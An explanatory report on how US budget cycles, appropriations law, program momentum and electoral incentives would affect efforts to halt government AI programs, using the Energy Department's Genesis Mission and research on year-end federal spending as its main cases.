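# Budget cycles, program momentum and electoral incentives as obstacles to halting government AI programs

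## What halting means for a government and for a company

Budget cycles, program momentum and electoral incentives are domestic reasons a government may continue an artificial intelligence (AI) program that some of its own officials would rather stop. Budget rules set when money arrives and expires. Program momentum is the tendency of a program to continue because of what people have already built around it, regardless of its current merits. Electoral incentives are the credit politicians hope to gain from a program and the blame they fear for ending it. A halt is a deliberate stop, temporary or permanent, to all or part of AI development.

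Interest in halts has grown with the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company was handing more and more of its development work to AI, and warned that a system able to design its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favored a pause, but only if several well-funded frontier labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing frontier development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier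 Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were requesting mechanisms for later use, not a slowdown now.

Such proposals assume that whoever decides to stop can do so in time. The signatories conceded that the tools for this do not yet exist. The decision to stop is also in doubt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

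### Buyer, sponsor, regulator

A government has three roles in AI. It buys systems, such as the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military find and select targets. It sponsors research, such as the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, an effort to apply AI to science. It can also order private developers to stop doing something with their own models, in which case the developers bear the cost.

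Companies develop most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A government could therefore end its own AI programs completely without coming close to ending frontier development. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the R Street Institute recounts. The government stopped being a customer, but Anthropic kept developing models and in April announced Mythos, its most powerful to that date.

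A government could in principle become the main developer. Berg and Ho (2025) worked out what that would take in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They assumed annual spending on the scale of the Apollo program at its peak, about 0.8% of US economic output or $244 billion. They also assumed that the government would consolidate computing power now in private hands, which by itself would give a single project four to five times the computing power of the largest existing one. They did not predict that such a project would happen. Their scenario has to start with the companies' chips, which suggests that companies hold most of the computing capacity.

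### The life of a public dollar

How quickly a government can stop its own programs depends on how far their funding has moved through the budget process. In a hypothetical case, a US agency wants a $100 million laboratory for testing AI models.

In February 2027 the president asks Congress for $100 million in the budget for fiscal year 2028. The US federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2028 begins on October 1, 2027, eight months after the request.

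Congress may then pass an authorization, a law that sets up the laboratory and its terms. The law might state that $100 million is "authorized to be appropriated", but this wording does not provide the money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) guide to budget terms explains that funding for such a program has to come in a later appropriation act. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit public money to a stated purpose for a stated time. Suppose Congress grants the full $100 million and gives the agency two fiscal years to commit it, until September 30, 2029.

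That law will probably be late. Until a full budget passes, a stopgap law called a continuing resolution can keep agencies running, usually near last year's funding, but it normally forbids them to start activities that the previous year's money did not cover. Congress has passed at least one continuing resolution in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), and since fiscal year 1998 they have run for an average of 118 days. Because the laboratory is new, an average delay would hold it up until late January 2028.

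Once it has the appropriation, the agency makes obligations, which are binding commitments such as signed contracts and grants. Suppose it has signed $70 million of contracts by July 2028. Payment comes last, as contractors deliver, and by that July the Treasury has paid out $25 million.

If the laboratory is halted that July, the agency cannot recover the $25 million it has already spent. It can recover only part of the $45 million under contract, because it will owe contractors for work they have done and for the cost of winding down. A halt can save all of the remaining $30 million, which is uncommitted.

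A military program can also become a program of record, which means it has its own place in the Pentagon's budget and multi-year plan. Planners then include it in each year's budget request unless somebody takes it out, whereas the managers of a pilot project must keep finding money for it.

### Four kinds of halt

Congress can let a program's funding lapse by leaving it out of the next appropriation act. Halting a program this way takes anywhere from weeks to a year or more, depending on the date and on how long earlier money remains usable. In the hypothetical case, even if Congress refused the laboratory any money for fiscal year 2029, the agency could still use its remaining $30 million to sign contracts until the end of September 2029.

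When Congress disagrees over a budget, it usually passes a stopgap law, called a continuing resolution, that funds existing programs at roughly the old rate. A program's opponents therefore generally need a finished budget that omits it. The first continuing resolution for fiscal year 2023, for example, ended money for a project once Congress enacted the regular appropriation act without any provision for it. If Congress passes neither a budget nor a stopgap, the result is a government shutdown, in which agencies without funding must by law cease operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. A shutdown is abrupt, but it affects good and bad programs alike and ends when Congress passes a funding law, so it is a poor way to stop AI work in particular.

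An agency head, or the president through the agency, can cancel a program and end the work in days or weeks, because standard federal contracts let the government terminate them for its own convenience. Settling the bills can take another year. To take back the unspent money, Congress must pass a rescission, a law cancelling funds before they expire. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president may propose a rescission and withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not agree in that time, the Act requires the president to release it.

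The quickest way for an agency to halt its own program is to pause the work and keep the money. Under a standard contract clause, a contracting officer can order a company in writing to stop work for up to 90 days, or longer if the company agrees. The officer must then let the work resume or terminate it. Congress can also impose a pause by withholding part of an appropriation until the agency has, for instance, delivered a safety report.

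A pause does not postpone the date when the money expires. If the agency stopped the laboratory in July 2028 and was still deliberating in October 2029, the uncommitted $30 million would have expired, and only Congress could revive it, through what CBO calls a reappropriation. A three-month pause therefore does the agency little harm, but an open-ended one, which an unsolved safety problem might call for, can end the project without anyone deciding to cancel it.

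**Ordering others to stop.** Of the four, only a legal order reaches frontier development in private companies, and the United States has tried a version of this. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), identifies the likely legal basis as export control regulations, which allow the department to impose a license requirement by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

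The order took effect in an evening. The government eased it on June 26 and lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Rozenshtein had expected both sides to want a quick settlement, in the government's case because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry.

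The episode is weaker evidence for a halt to development than it looks. The letter dealt with who could use two finished models, and nothing in Anthropic's account of it forbade the company to train another. The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein doubted that using a model remotely counts as an "export", and pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also found the regulations a strained fit. No court settled the question before the order ended.

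Other existing powers might reach further. In a 2024 legal survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI considered the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defense. In theory, the president could allocate scarce chips only to developers who meet safety conditions, or order the rest to put other work first. The Institute thought this unlikely. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and Congress had renewed the Act only until September 2025, so using it after that would require another renewal. The Institute concluded that a full system for licensing the creation of frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

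In practice, something like licensing has begun anyway. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the Anthropic order turned this framework into licensing that is voluntary in name only. The power to hold back a release still falls short of the power to stop the research that leads to it.

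A statute could close that gap. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill has not become law. Congress would have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. That would take months at best, and more plausibly years for major AI legislation.

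### How a company pays for itself, and who can stop it

An AI company gets its money from customers, whose payments are its revenue, and from investors. When it spends more cash than it takes in, the shortfall over a given period is its cash burn, and investors cover it. In a private funding round, a few large investors buy newly issued shares at a negotiated price; in a public offering, anyone can buy. Only new shares bring the company money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it went public, states that the company will receive nothing from shares sold by existing holders. The two best-known companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are in very different positions. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*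 (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI forecasts its revenue will triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion, and that in early December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic's November offering raised more than $100 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) reckons in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that even before the offering, the company had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year.

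A company can halt its own AI work without an appropriation or an act of Congress. Its executives and board can stop a training run, hold back a finished model or withdraw one from sale, and the June order showed that a withdrawal can happen within hours. At Anthropic, outside shareholders could not easily overrule such decisions. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board.

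A company that halted its AI work would still have to pay for what it had ordered. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and like a government's obligations, these bind the company even if it no longer wants the computing power. Competitors would also carry on. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories acknowledged that no lab can realistically slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to try.

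Companies that agree to slow down together may face antitrust suits, because they are competitors jointly restricting their output. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, which gives them a defense against such suits. The Institute for Law & AI lists a pause in the growth of training runs among the things such an agreement could cover.

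## The annual budget cycle and the Genesis Mission

Most US government programs need money from Congress every year, but Congress usually cannot stop one by doing nothing, because the stopgap funding that follows a late budget continues even the programs that nobody mentions. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has operated under two such stopgaps in its first year. Congress has kept the program going but refused the new office that its sponsors wanted for it.

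### What a stopgap carries forward

The current continuing resolution covers October 1 to December 11, 2026. Congress passed it unusually early, which spared members a shutdown fight before the November elections. The Senate voted 90 to 6 in early August and the House followed by 370 to 48, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). Congress had not finished any of the 12 annual spending bills when the stopgap became law on September 2, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *What Is a Continuing Resolution*.

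The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* describes the House version of the law, which extends fiscal year 2026 funding, bars new or faster weapons production at the Pentagon, and places a general ban on new activities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), ends a project's stopgap money on December 11, or sooner if Congress passes a full-year law.

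The ban on new projects during a stopgap doesn't apply to a project if money for it was available the year before, even if the agency spent none of that money on it. An official can therefore start a project during a stopgap if it fits under a heading that Congress already funds, but has to wait if it needs a new one.

The Genesis Mission began under a stopgap. On November 12, 2025, President Trump signed a continuing resolution that ran to January 30, 2026 and covered agencies under nine of the 12 annual appropriations bills (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025). The Energy Department was one of those agencies, and Trump launched the program later that month. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that by mid-December the department had announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at its national laboratories.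 The laboratories had worked on AI for years, so the department already had budget headings for this spending.

The 2026 stopgap has had a mixed effect on the program, because it has delayed both the cuts and the growth that the administration requested. The department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's research in physics, chemistry and computing, can spend at the rate of last year's $8.25 billion, or about $1.6 billion for the 72 days to December 11 by a simple day count. The administration had asked for a cut to $7.1 billion, which would have allowed about $1.4 billion over the same period. It had also asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to run the Genesis Mission. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026), Congress enacted no funding for that office in 2026, so there is no earlier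 funding for the stopgap to continue.

They could wait much longer. Since 2000, Congress has passed four laws that funded at least some agencies by continuing resolution for a full year, and the one for fiscal year 2025 covered all 12 appropriations bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*.

### How long the money lasts

The deadline for committing an appropriation affects how well the program it funds survives a change of mind in Congress. An agency must commit annual money within one fiscal year, so it hurries to do so each September. Multi-year money lasts for a longer stated period, and no-year money has no deadline.

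The Office of Science runs mostly on no-year money, which remains available "until expended". The exception is about $227 million in 2026 for staff and administration, which lasts two years. If Congress gave the office nothing next year, its managers could keep spending what was left from earlier years until it ran out. Leftover money also helps in a shutdown. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* (2026) explains that the Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from committing money without an appropriation. An earlier appropriation with no deadline still counts, so a laboratory with money left can keep working for a while.

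Congress can also fund programs outside the annual bills through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In July 2025 it used reconciliation to give the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency $3.885 billion, available through fiscal year 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). That money would remain available even if a later Congress left the agency out of an annual bill. The same law gave the department $150 million, available until September 2026, to start building AI models for science.

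A simple majority can take back money that an earlier one approved. The 2025 law also cancelled all the uncommitted money left from the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 reconciliation law, including some that Energy Department programs could have used in 2027.

### When a president declines to spend

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 because President Nixon had refused to spend money on programs he opposed. Besides the 45-day procedure for proposing a rescission, the Act lets a president delay spending for a few reasons, such as preparing for a contingency or saving money through greater efficiency, but not because the president disagrees with the program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, investigates suspected violations, and its head can sue to have the money released. Before 2025 it had sued only once, in 1975.

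The second Trump administration has pushed against these limits. In July 2025 it used the ordinary procedure, and Congress agreed to cancel about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid. In late August the president proposed canceling another $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so late that the 45 days would run past the end of the fiscal year on September 30. The money would expire before he had to release it, even if Congress did not agree to cancel it. GAO considers this maneuver, known as a pocket rescission, illegal.

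On September 26, 2025, the Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued. The provisional order did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful or whether the 1974 Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional, as the president's budget director, Russell Vought, argues. But the Court indicated that the aid groups that sued probably could not enforce the appropriation in the way they had tried. The Act's limits remain law, though people who lose money when a president ignores them have less chance of getting a court to intervene.

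In August 2025 GAO concluded that the National Institutes of Health had broken the Impoundment Control Act by withholding money for grants. Cancelling grants already awarded raises different legal questions. The Energy Department ended $7.6 billion of clean energy grants, all in states that had voted for Kamala Harris, and a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that this political targeting was illegal (Cummings 2026, *$7.6 Billion in Clean Energy Grants Terminated*). A department that ended a whole program in every state, and gave a reason connected to the work, would have a stronger legal case.

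A pocket rescission also works only on money that expires. Most Office of Science money has no expiry date, so a president could not cancel it by holding it until it expired. The main source of Genesis money is therefore harder to withhold than the foreign aid was.

### From an order to 297 projects

The Genesis Mission is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. It would join the supercomputers, experimental facilities and data of the department's 17 national laboratories into a single platform that AI systems can use. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, has had to build the program largely from existing budgets.

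Most Genesis Mission projects apply AI to other fields, such as fusion, geothermal energy and enzyme design, and companies supply many of the models. A halt to frontier AI development could let that work continue. One part of the mission is closer to the worry about an intelligence explosion. In its 2027 budget request, the Department of Energy describes "self-improving AI models" for science, which the Transformational AI Models Consortium is developing with companies. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for the consortium in the December 2025 awards. The phrase may well mean something more limited here than it would at an AI company, but anyone drafting a halt to AI that improves AI would have to decide whether the halt covers this work.

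The main call for projects came in the spring of 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* describes two sizes of award for work on more than 20 national challenges. Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department received more than 5,000 proposals from all 50 states. Gil said this was about two and a half times the department's next largest response, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

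The department selected 278 projects in July. In October it added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and a few smaller ones, which brought the first-year cohort to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

### Who has a reason to defend it

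Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects chosen in July, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Counting partners, 342 institutions take part, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory alone leads seven projects and contributes to 30 more, according to its *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026). If the program stopped, Brookhaven's managers would lose funding for dozens of projects at once, and the area's members of Congress would hear about it.

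Applicants came from all 50 states, but this gives the program less political protection than it might seem to, because the department rejected more than nine in ten proposals. A rejected team may lobby for a bigger second round, but it loses nothing if there isn't one.

The selected teams also have a fairly weak claim to the money. When the department announced the July selections, it reserved the right to cancel any of them, for any reason, before signing an award. Most of the awards are probably small, because $293 million would pay for fewer than 50 Phase II projects even at the minimum of $6 million each. The large majority of the 297 are therefore likely to be nine-month grants that end on their own in 2027. Phase I teams have until December 17, 2026, six days after the stopgap runs out, to apply for Phase II, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice of the call,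 *The Genesis Mission*. If the department stopped the program before making those awards, most teams would lose only the chance of a large grant, since only a minority would already have one.

About 15 other agencies have joined the Genesis Mission and committed more than $5 billion in total, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced in July. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* treats the commitment as one of the clearest signs that the administration is moving research money toward AI. Kratsios acknowledged the same day that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026) in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, so much of the $5 billion is likely to come out of research budgets the agencies would have had anyway. The commitment still creates defenders, because managers whose projects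 carry the Genesis name can point to a presidential priority when budgets shrink. But the name would also make those projects easier to find and cut under a president who disliked the program.

Industry has promised a further $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers), according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Congress does not vote on these in-kind contributions, so they can continue when federal funding is tight. The companies have good reason to want the program to last, because scientists in it learn to use their products. But they would lose less than a laboratory if it ended, because they could sell the computing time to someone else.

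Many of these companies belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 in November. The consortium gives them, along with universities and philanthropies, an existing way to act together. In June the department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, so a later administration that wanted to end the program would have to explain the decision to an ally.

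These commitments are all about a year old at most, and nobody has yet tried to end the program, so we can only guess how hard its beneficiaries would fight to keep it. Gil does not think their support is enough. He told Axios that for his work to last, Congress must appropriate more money for research and pass a bipartisan law that gives the Genesis Mission a basis in statute. "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress," he told Wilkinson in November.

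### Whether other research is paying for it

When the department announced its AI and fusion offices on November 20, 2025, Cho reported that some scientists feared it would carve the new offices out of the Office of Science.

The budget request for 2027 gave them more reason to worry. It would cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion and give roughly the same amount, $1.2 billion, to the AI office. All the offices under Gil would together receive $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

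The cuts would fall mostly on fields far from AI. Biological and environmental research would lose 54% of its funding, while advanced computing would lose 1%. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that, within environmental research, the request would cut modeling of Earth and the environment by 76% and redirect what remained toward AI and the Genesis Mission.

The budget would sharply cut Office of Science money for some laboratories, from $227 million to $139 million at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state and from $607 million to $476 million at SLAC in California. Sixteen of the department's laboratories take part in Genesis projects. Their directors have reason to welcome the program but also to fight the budget that came with it, which makes them awkward allies for Gil.

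Some critics think the diversion has already begun. Griffin (2026) claims in a company blog post, *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, that the department is moving nearly 10% of an $8.4 billion Office of Science budget into Genesis grants. That would be about $840 million. The December awards and the spring call total $613 million, and several of the offices behind the call are outside the Office of Science, so Griffin's figure looks too high.

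Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The accounts partly support him. The $1.2 billion would have come from money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects in the 2021 infrastructure law, so refusing it would not by itself return any money to physics or biology. The Office of Science also did not shrink in the program's first year.

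The office's regular budget barely grew, though, from $8.24 billion in 2025 to $8.25 billion in 2026, with another $150 million from the infrastructure law. Genesis awards that the office pays for out of a flat budget leave less for its other work. Gil says the program needs additional investment. The critics agree but doubt that the money is coming. Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Axios that the administration's scientific goals were hard to reconcile with four decades of decline in public research spending. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the program could not substitute for other agencies' research.

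### What Congress gave and refused

Congress had already rejected Trump's proposal to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion for 2026. The law Congress passed in January gave the office $8.4 billion, including the infrastructure money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The administration then proposed a cut of almost the same size for 2027. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents universities and other research groups, asked Congress to reject that cut and provide $9.5 billion, according to the Association of American Universities.

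In May, the House Appropriations Committee produced a 2027 bill that left out the $1.2 billion for the AI office and the $3.5 billion that the administration wanted to move from infrastructure projects to power plants. The committee also did not fund a separate fusion office, and it reversed most of the cut to biological and environmental research.

Even so, the House Appropriations Committee did not oppose the program. Its *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* lists support for Trump's Genesis order among the bill's merits, and *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) notes that the bill would increase spending on AI. Congress had also redirected some infrastructure money to science a few months earlier, according to *Congress Cuts Dept. of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* by Taxpayers for Common Sense, so there was no principle against touching that money. *DOE's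 FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), offers a likelier explanation. It reports that appropriators were tired of the department's reorganizations and might keep the old accounts and let the department divide the money internally.

The Senate committee's draft, released in November, also omits the $1.2 billion and recommends a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three existing offices. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the administration wanted the $1.2 billion for one new office, largely to install and run seven supercomputers, while the ceiling applies to research and other work in existing accounts. The ceiling also does not guarantee the program any funding.

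This was the first real test for the beneficiaries of the Genesis Mission, and they did not get the money. The Office of Science has an older and larger constituency, which held off the cut for 2026 and has won back part of the cut proposed for 2027. This suggests that Congress defends established research programs with some vigor, but does not yet give much of that protection to a program that is only a year old.

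As of early December 2026, the December 11 deadline has not passed. Wilkinson reported in late November that lawmakers would have less than two weeks after their return to reach a compromise. None of the three possible outcomes would end the Genesis Mission. If Congress passes a full-year law like the Senate draft, the program will continue under a ceiling. If it passes another stopgap, existing work will continue at last year's level and the AI office will keep waiting. If it does neither, much of the department will shut down, but laboratories with no-year money can keep working for a time.

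### What stopping it would take

A president could end most of the program without impounding anything. The 1974 Act protects appropriations, and Congress has not made one for the Genesis Mission by name. The Office of Science's table of the amounts that Congress controls lists research fields and construction projects, including advanced computing research at $1.1 billion, but not Genesis. The department could stop the Genesis awards it pays for with the advanced computing money and spend that money on other computing research.

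To halt the Genesis Mission, the president would revoke the 2025 order and tell the department to make no new awards. Phase I grants would expire on their own during 2027. Projects at the national laboratories could stop within weeks, since the department owns the laboratories and directs the contractors that run them. Three-year awards would be harder to end. The largest in the July group is a $60 million nuclear energy project, and ending it early could lead to settlement costs and perhaps a lawsuit. About 15 other agencies would also need instructions, and each would have its own grants to end. Still, a determined president could probably finish most of this in under a year.

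A separate $1.2 billion appropriation for the AI office would have made the program harder for a later president to drop, because a president who shut the office down and left the money unspent would have been impounding it. Congress made dropping the program easier by folding it into older accounts. The law that Gil wants could reverse this if it required the department to run the program rather than merely permitting it. A spending ceiling does not, because a department that spends nothing stays under it.

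The missing line makes the Genesis Mission harder for Congress to halt, because members cannot strike out an item that the bill does not contain. If they left the program unmentioned, the department could continue it under the existing headings. They would have to add a sentence forbidding agencies to spend money on the program, and define the program tightly enough that the department could not evade the ban by renaming it. The ban would have to cover money left over from earlier years, or the Office of Science could keep spending its old balances. It would also have to cover the other agencies, which get their money from several bills. Such a ban normally lasts one fiscal year, so Congress would have to renew it.

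Trump created the Genesis Mission and would probably veto a stand-alone bill banning it. Opponents would have a better chance if they put the ban into a spending bill that the government needs to stay open, because a veto could then cause a shutdown. Congress has to pass one such bill by December 11, and the House and Senate drafts would both fund the mission.

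## Money that expires and the rush to spend it

US agencies must commit most of their annual appropriations by September 30 or lose them, a rule called use-it-or-lose-it budgeting. Most of the Energy Department's science money is an exception and has no deadline. Economists have measured how the deadline affects federal contracts. It makes pausing a program late in the year expensive, but it does much less to explain why programs last for decades.

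### Why agencies save and then rush

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) gives the standard explanation. An agency does not know in October what it will need by the following September, and it cannot easily get more money before then, so a prudent manager holds some back. If no emergency comes, the manager has money left over in September, and almost any purchase is better for the agency than returning it.

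In the simplest version of their model, Congress gives an agency a budget B, which the agency splits between two halves of the year. Spending an amount x in one half is worth αv(x). The function v rises with x, but ever more slowly, because the agency pays for its best projects first. The number α measures how much the agency needs the money in that half, and the agency learns it only when the half begins. Any money left at year's end goes back to the Treasury.

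As an illustration, with numbers that are not from the paper, let B be 100, let v(x) be √x, and let α be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. In the first half, the agency picks the amount x₁ that maximizes

α₁√x₁ + √(100 − x₁).

The second term has no α in front of it because α averages 1. The best choice is x₁ = 100α₁²/(1 + α₁²), which makes the expected value of the last dollar the same in both halves. The agency spends 20 in the first half if it is quiet (α₁ = 0.5) and 69 if it is busy (α₁ = 1.5), for an average of 45, which leaves an average of 55 for the second half. The average value of each dollar falls from about 0.165 in the first half to 0.131 in the second.

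If both halves are quiet, the agency spends 20 and then the remaining 80. Suppose each dollar costs society 0.05 in the same units of value. Only 25 would be worth spending in the second half, because each dollar after that yields less than 0.05. The agency spends the other 55 anyway, because it gains nothing from money it returns. Liebman and Mahoney call such spending wasteful, and it occurs in their model even though the agency's managers are honest and competent.

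### The September surge

Liebman and Mahoney tested the model on 14.6 million federal purchases, worth $2.6 trillion, from fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the year, compared with 1.9% if they had spent at an even pace. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them about a phone call that came every September 30 at 9 p.m. The fiscal year had just ended in the East, and the caller asked whether the office could use some money in its remaining three hours. The data fit this story, as small contracts in the Pacific time zone jumped by 75% on the last day.

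Late budgets make the rush worse. A ten-week delay in passing appropriations raised the share of the year's spending that fell in its last three months from about 27% to about 29%.

The surge has continued. The Pentagon committed $93.4 billion in grants and contracts in September 2025, including $50.1 billion in the last five working days, according to Open the Books' *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners*. Open the Books, which campaigns against government waste, believes this was the most any federal agency had ever spent on grants and contracts in a month. It was less exceptional as a share of the year's spending. The Pentagon's unclassified contracts for the fiscal year came to $521 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026), so September accounted for at most about 18% of the contract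 money, and probably somewhat less because the September figure includes grants. September's share across the government was 16.5% in 2004 to 2009.

In 2026 the Pentagon rushed to commit money meant to last several years. In late July it still had more than $75 billion uncommitted from the $156 billion it had received through reconciliation a year earlier. Any of that money left uncommitted on October 1 faced an automatic 8.3% cut, so the department stood to lose at most about $6 billion. By September 30 it had committed about 90% of the total, which implies roughly $60 billion in ten weeks, according to Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026). The cut may not have been the only reason for the rush, since Democratic senators had raised the unspent money at a hearing in July.

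### Whether the rushed contracts are worse

To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used government ratings of 686 large information technology projects worth $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, the increase is 2.3 times or more, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017).

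A few large failures account for much of the gap in ratings between projects funded in the last week of the fiscal year and those funded earlier. Weighted by cost, 49% of last-week spending went to projects rated in the bottom two of five bands, compared with 9% for the rest of the year. When every project counts equally, the figures are 11% and 6%. The gap comes entirely from the judgment of each agency's chief information officer. Scores for cost and schedule showed no significant difference, but they are a poor guide because agencies can reset a milestone after missing it.

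A later study, Fichtner and Albanese's *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (2018), did not find the drop. It covered 208 federal IT projects from 2014 to 2017. The 57 that began in September had an average rating of 4.1 out of 5, slightly above the others' 3.9. The method was cruder, using simple correlations without controlling for the agency or type of project. Fichtner and Albanese also looked at the last month as a whole, which would make a rush confined to the final days harder to see. That cannot fully explain the different result, because Liebman and Mahoney found lower quality across the last month too. Both studies depend on ratings by chief information officers, which may not be very reliable. Fichtner and Albanese cite a government audit that found the ratings had understated the risk in 19 of 25 Pentagon projects.

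Evidence from Ukraine uses prices instead of such ratings. In *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, Klymak and Baumann (2022) studied 10.79 million government purchases, most of them small. In the last month of the year, firms quoted prices at least 1% higher relative to the government's own estimate for each job. The researchers also estimated that firms charged margins about 7.5% higher on tenders with little competition. American sellers know about the deadline too. Open the Books quotes a 2024 message in which Hewlett-Packard urged its staff to take advantage of the last-week rush, using the same 8.7% figure that Liebman and Mahoney had found.

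The surge itself is therefore well established, while the evidence that it lowers quality is decent but mixed.

### The price of a pause in July

An agency with $100 million of one-year money for AI systems would commit $27 million of it in the last three months of the fiscal year if it followed the average pattern for federal agencies in Liebman and Mahoney's data. If it signed no contracts from July through September, that $27 million would expire. If it paused from October through December instead, it would lose nothing, because it could still sign the delayed contracts by the following September.

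The agency might lose more the year after if Congress takes unspent money as a sign that the agency needs less and sets a lower budget. Economists call this the ratchet effect. One remedy for the deadline is rollover, which lets an agency carry unspent money into the next year. The table shows how rollover and the ratchet effect interact, in millions of dollars.

| What happens after the pause | Committed in the year of the pause | Available the next year | Lost over two years |
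|---|---|---|---|
| No rollover, same budget next year | 73 | 100 | 27 |
| No rollover, next budget cut to 73 | 73 | 73 | 54 |
| Rollover, same budget next year | 73 | 127 | 0 |
| Rollover, next budget cut to 73 | 73 | 100 | 27 |

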